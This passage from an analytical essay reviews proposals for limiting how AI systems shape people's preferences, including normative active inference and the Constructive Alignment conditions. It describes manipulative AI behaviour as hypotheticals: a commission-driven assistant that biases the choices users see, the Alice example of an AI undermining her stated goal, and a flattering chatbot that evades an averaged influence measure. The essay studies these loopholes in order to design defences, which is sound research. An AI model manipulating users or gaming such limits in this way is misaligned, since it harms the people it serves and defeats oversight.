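Approval also depends on which options the user sees. The simulated user compares each movement with the others in the batch, so a poor movement is likely to win approval if the rest are worse. The controller in the study generated its movements at random, but a travel assistant that earns a commission from one hotel could win approval for that hotel by listing it beside three terrible ones.

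Asking therefore protects people from an AI acting on an untested guess about their wishes, but it leaves the AI free to influence the answer. A more revealing simulation would let the user's goal drift towards what the broker showed. Researchers could then train the broker on how well the arm satisfied the user's current goal, and check how well the arm satisfied the original one. If the first score rose while the second fell, the broker would have learned to change the user's goal instead of serving the user.

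### Rules that depend on the situation

Another approach is to build legal and social norms into the agent's preferences, as Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) suggest in *Normative active inference*. They treat laws as determining which of a person's preferences apply in a given situation, after considering whether laws instead change what people want or what they believe about the results of their actions. Their agent therefore has several sets of preferences and infers from cues which set applies.

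They demonstrate this with a simulated self-driving car that can move into the right-hand lane to let an emergency vehicle pass. A dashed line means the car may cross, and a solid line means it should stay in its lane. If it crosses a solid line, other drivers honk, which it prefers to avoid. It mildly prefers reaching the right-hand lane in normal conditions, and this preference is much stronger in an emergency.

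The car initially gives an emergency a probability of 12.5%. It expects to hear a siren 87.5% of the time in an emergency and 12.5% of the time otherwise. If the situation stays the same, hearing a siren once raises the probability of an emergency to 50%, and hearing it again raises that probability to 87.5%. Suppose, using invented values, that the right-hand lane is worth 1 point normally and 4 in an emergency, and that honking subtracts 3. Crossing a full line is then worth −0.5 points after the first siren and 0.6 after the second, so the car waits for the second before crossing.

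Constant and colleagues ran the car through seven combinations of lines and sirens, with ten decisions in each. It crossed dashed lines with or without a siren, but crossed full lines only when there was a siren, despite the honking. It was less confident in its choices when there was no siren, which the researchers interpret as vigilance. They suggest that a coloured light on the roof could show other drivers how confident the car is. This would make the car easier to predict without requiring anyone else to change.

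The paper lists manipulation of users' beliefs among the risks of AI systems that plan far ahead. As a remedy, it suggests making such systems take norms into account throughout their plans. The simulation doesn't test this, because the car cannot change anyone's beliefs, and no real drivers took part.

The car learns to respect the full line only because it prefers not to be honked at, which also suggests a weakness. For a manipulative AI, the equivalent of honking would be a complaint, but people who don't realize they've been manipulated won't complain. Designers would have to make the AI averse to manipulation itself, and the AI would need some way to recognize manipulation, which is much harder to detect than a siren.

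Constant and colleagues say that agents could learn local norms by observing people, such as that pedestrians in France tend to ignore a red light when there is no danger, while those in Germany may wait. Learning norms this way is risky if the AI also influences what people do. Suppose 5% of customers share their location with a shopping assistant at first, and 60% do after a year of repeated requests. The surprise of a customer sharing it falls from 3.00 nats to 0.51. An assistant that learned its norms from customers' behaviour would then treat sharing as normal, even though its own requests had caused the increase.

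Built-in norms can therefore block manipulation that the AI can recognize and that breaks a rule the designers have written. They don't block influence that is legal, unnoticed or already common. The car also breaks a rule when something else matters enough, which is sensible when an ambulance is coming. But if a rule against manipulation were built the same way, the AI would break it whenever it judged the stakes high enough.

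### Limits on how far an AI may change someone

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the premise that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should regulate that influence. It divides preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. The AI would act on its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five conditions:

- Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict between a person's different kinds of preference.
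- Reflective endorsement: judging by the preferences they have at the end, the person should approve of what happened.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences should not move too far or too quickly from where they would have gone under a chosen baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI should not, on average, increase the factual errors that affect what the person wants.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it should protect the person's ability to choose later.

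Reflective endorsement would not be enough by itself, because manipulation can change the person endorsing. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The AI finds that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging better habits, so it supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up content and approves of what it did, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

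The condition on factual errors would rule out some of this. If the AI soothed Alice by understating the risks of her diet, it would break the rule by making her beliefs less accurate. The rule also covers misleading her with carefully selected truths, because it concerns what she ends up believing. However, the proposal allows an AI to correct existing errors but does not require it. In the example of the contaminated well, an AI that falsely reported clean water would break the rule by strengthening the woman's mistake, but one that said nothing would not, because her error would stay the same.

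Inner coherence also has a loophole, because the condition does not specify which of two conflicting preferences should give way. A father may work long hours to support his family and then have little time for them. The paper suggests that he may need to change his work goals to fit his commitment to his family. But the conflict would also disappear if the AI taught him to care less about his family.

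The limit on influence could prevent that. Unlike scoring by a person's original model, it allows some change. It measures the AI's influence at time t by

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

where θ_t is the person's preferences, π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the baseline and d is a measure of distance. One limit applies to Δ at each step and another to its total over time. Because the total counts the gap again at every step, a change that lasts a year uses up far more of the allowance than one that lasts a week, even if the person values it.

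The formula also compares average preferences, which can hide large changes. Suppose a voter's position can range from −1 for one party to 1 for the other, and without the AI she would stay at 0. A chatbot reinforces her support for whichever party she mentions first, so she is equally likely to end up at −1 or 1. Her average position is 0, so the measured influence is zero, even though she moves as far as she can in either case. The flattering chatbot that strengthened whatever opinion its user voiced could escape the limit in the same way. Designers could fix this by measuring how far each person moves in each case before averaging.

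How much influence a system is judged to have also depends on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention as the baseline for some uses and a human tutor for education. PUMA's successes would all count as influence if the baseline were no counselling, but they might count as very little if it were a good human counsellor. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, violence or discrimination.

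The five conditions are a formal sketch, without set limits or an agreed way to measure preferences, and nobody has tested them on people. The paper cites large experiments on how existing platforms influence their users. In one, researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users and found changes in the emotions they expressed. In another, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. These experiments support the premise that technology shapes people, but they don't support the proposed limits.

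Researchers could test the limits by randomly giving volunteers an AI with the limits, an AI without them or no AI, then tracking how their preferences and beliefs changed. They would need to record what each volunteer wanted at the start, because approval at the end could come from someone the AI had served well or from someone like Alice.
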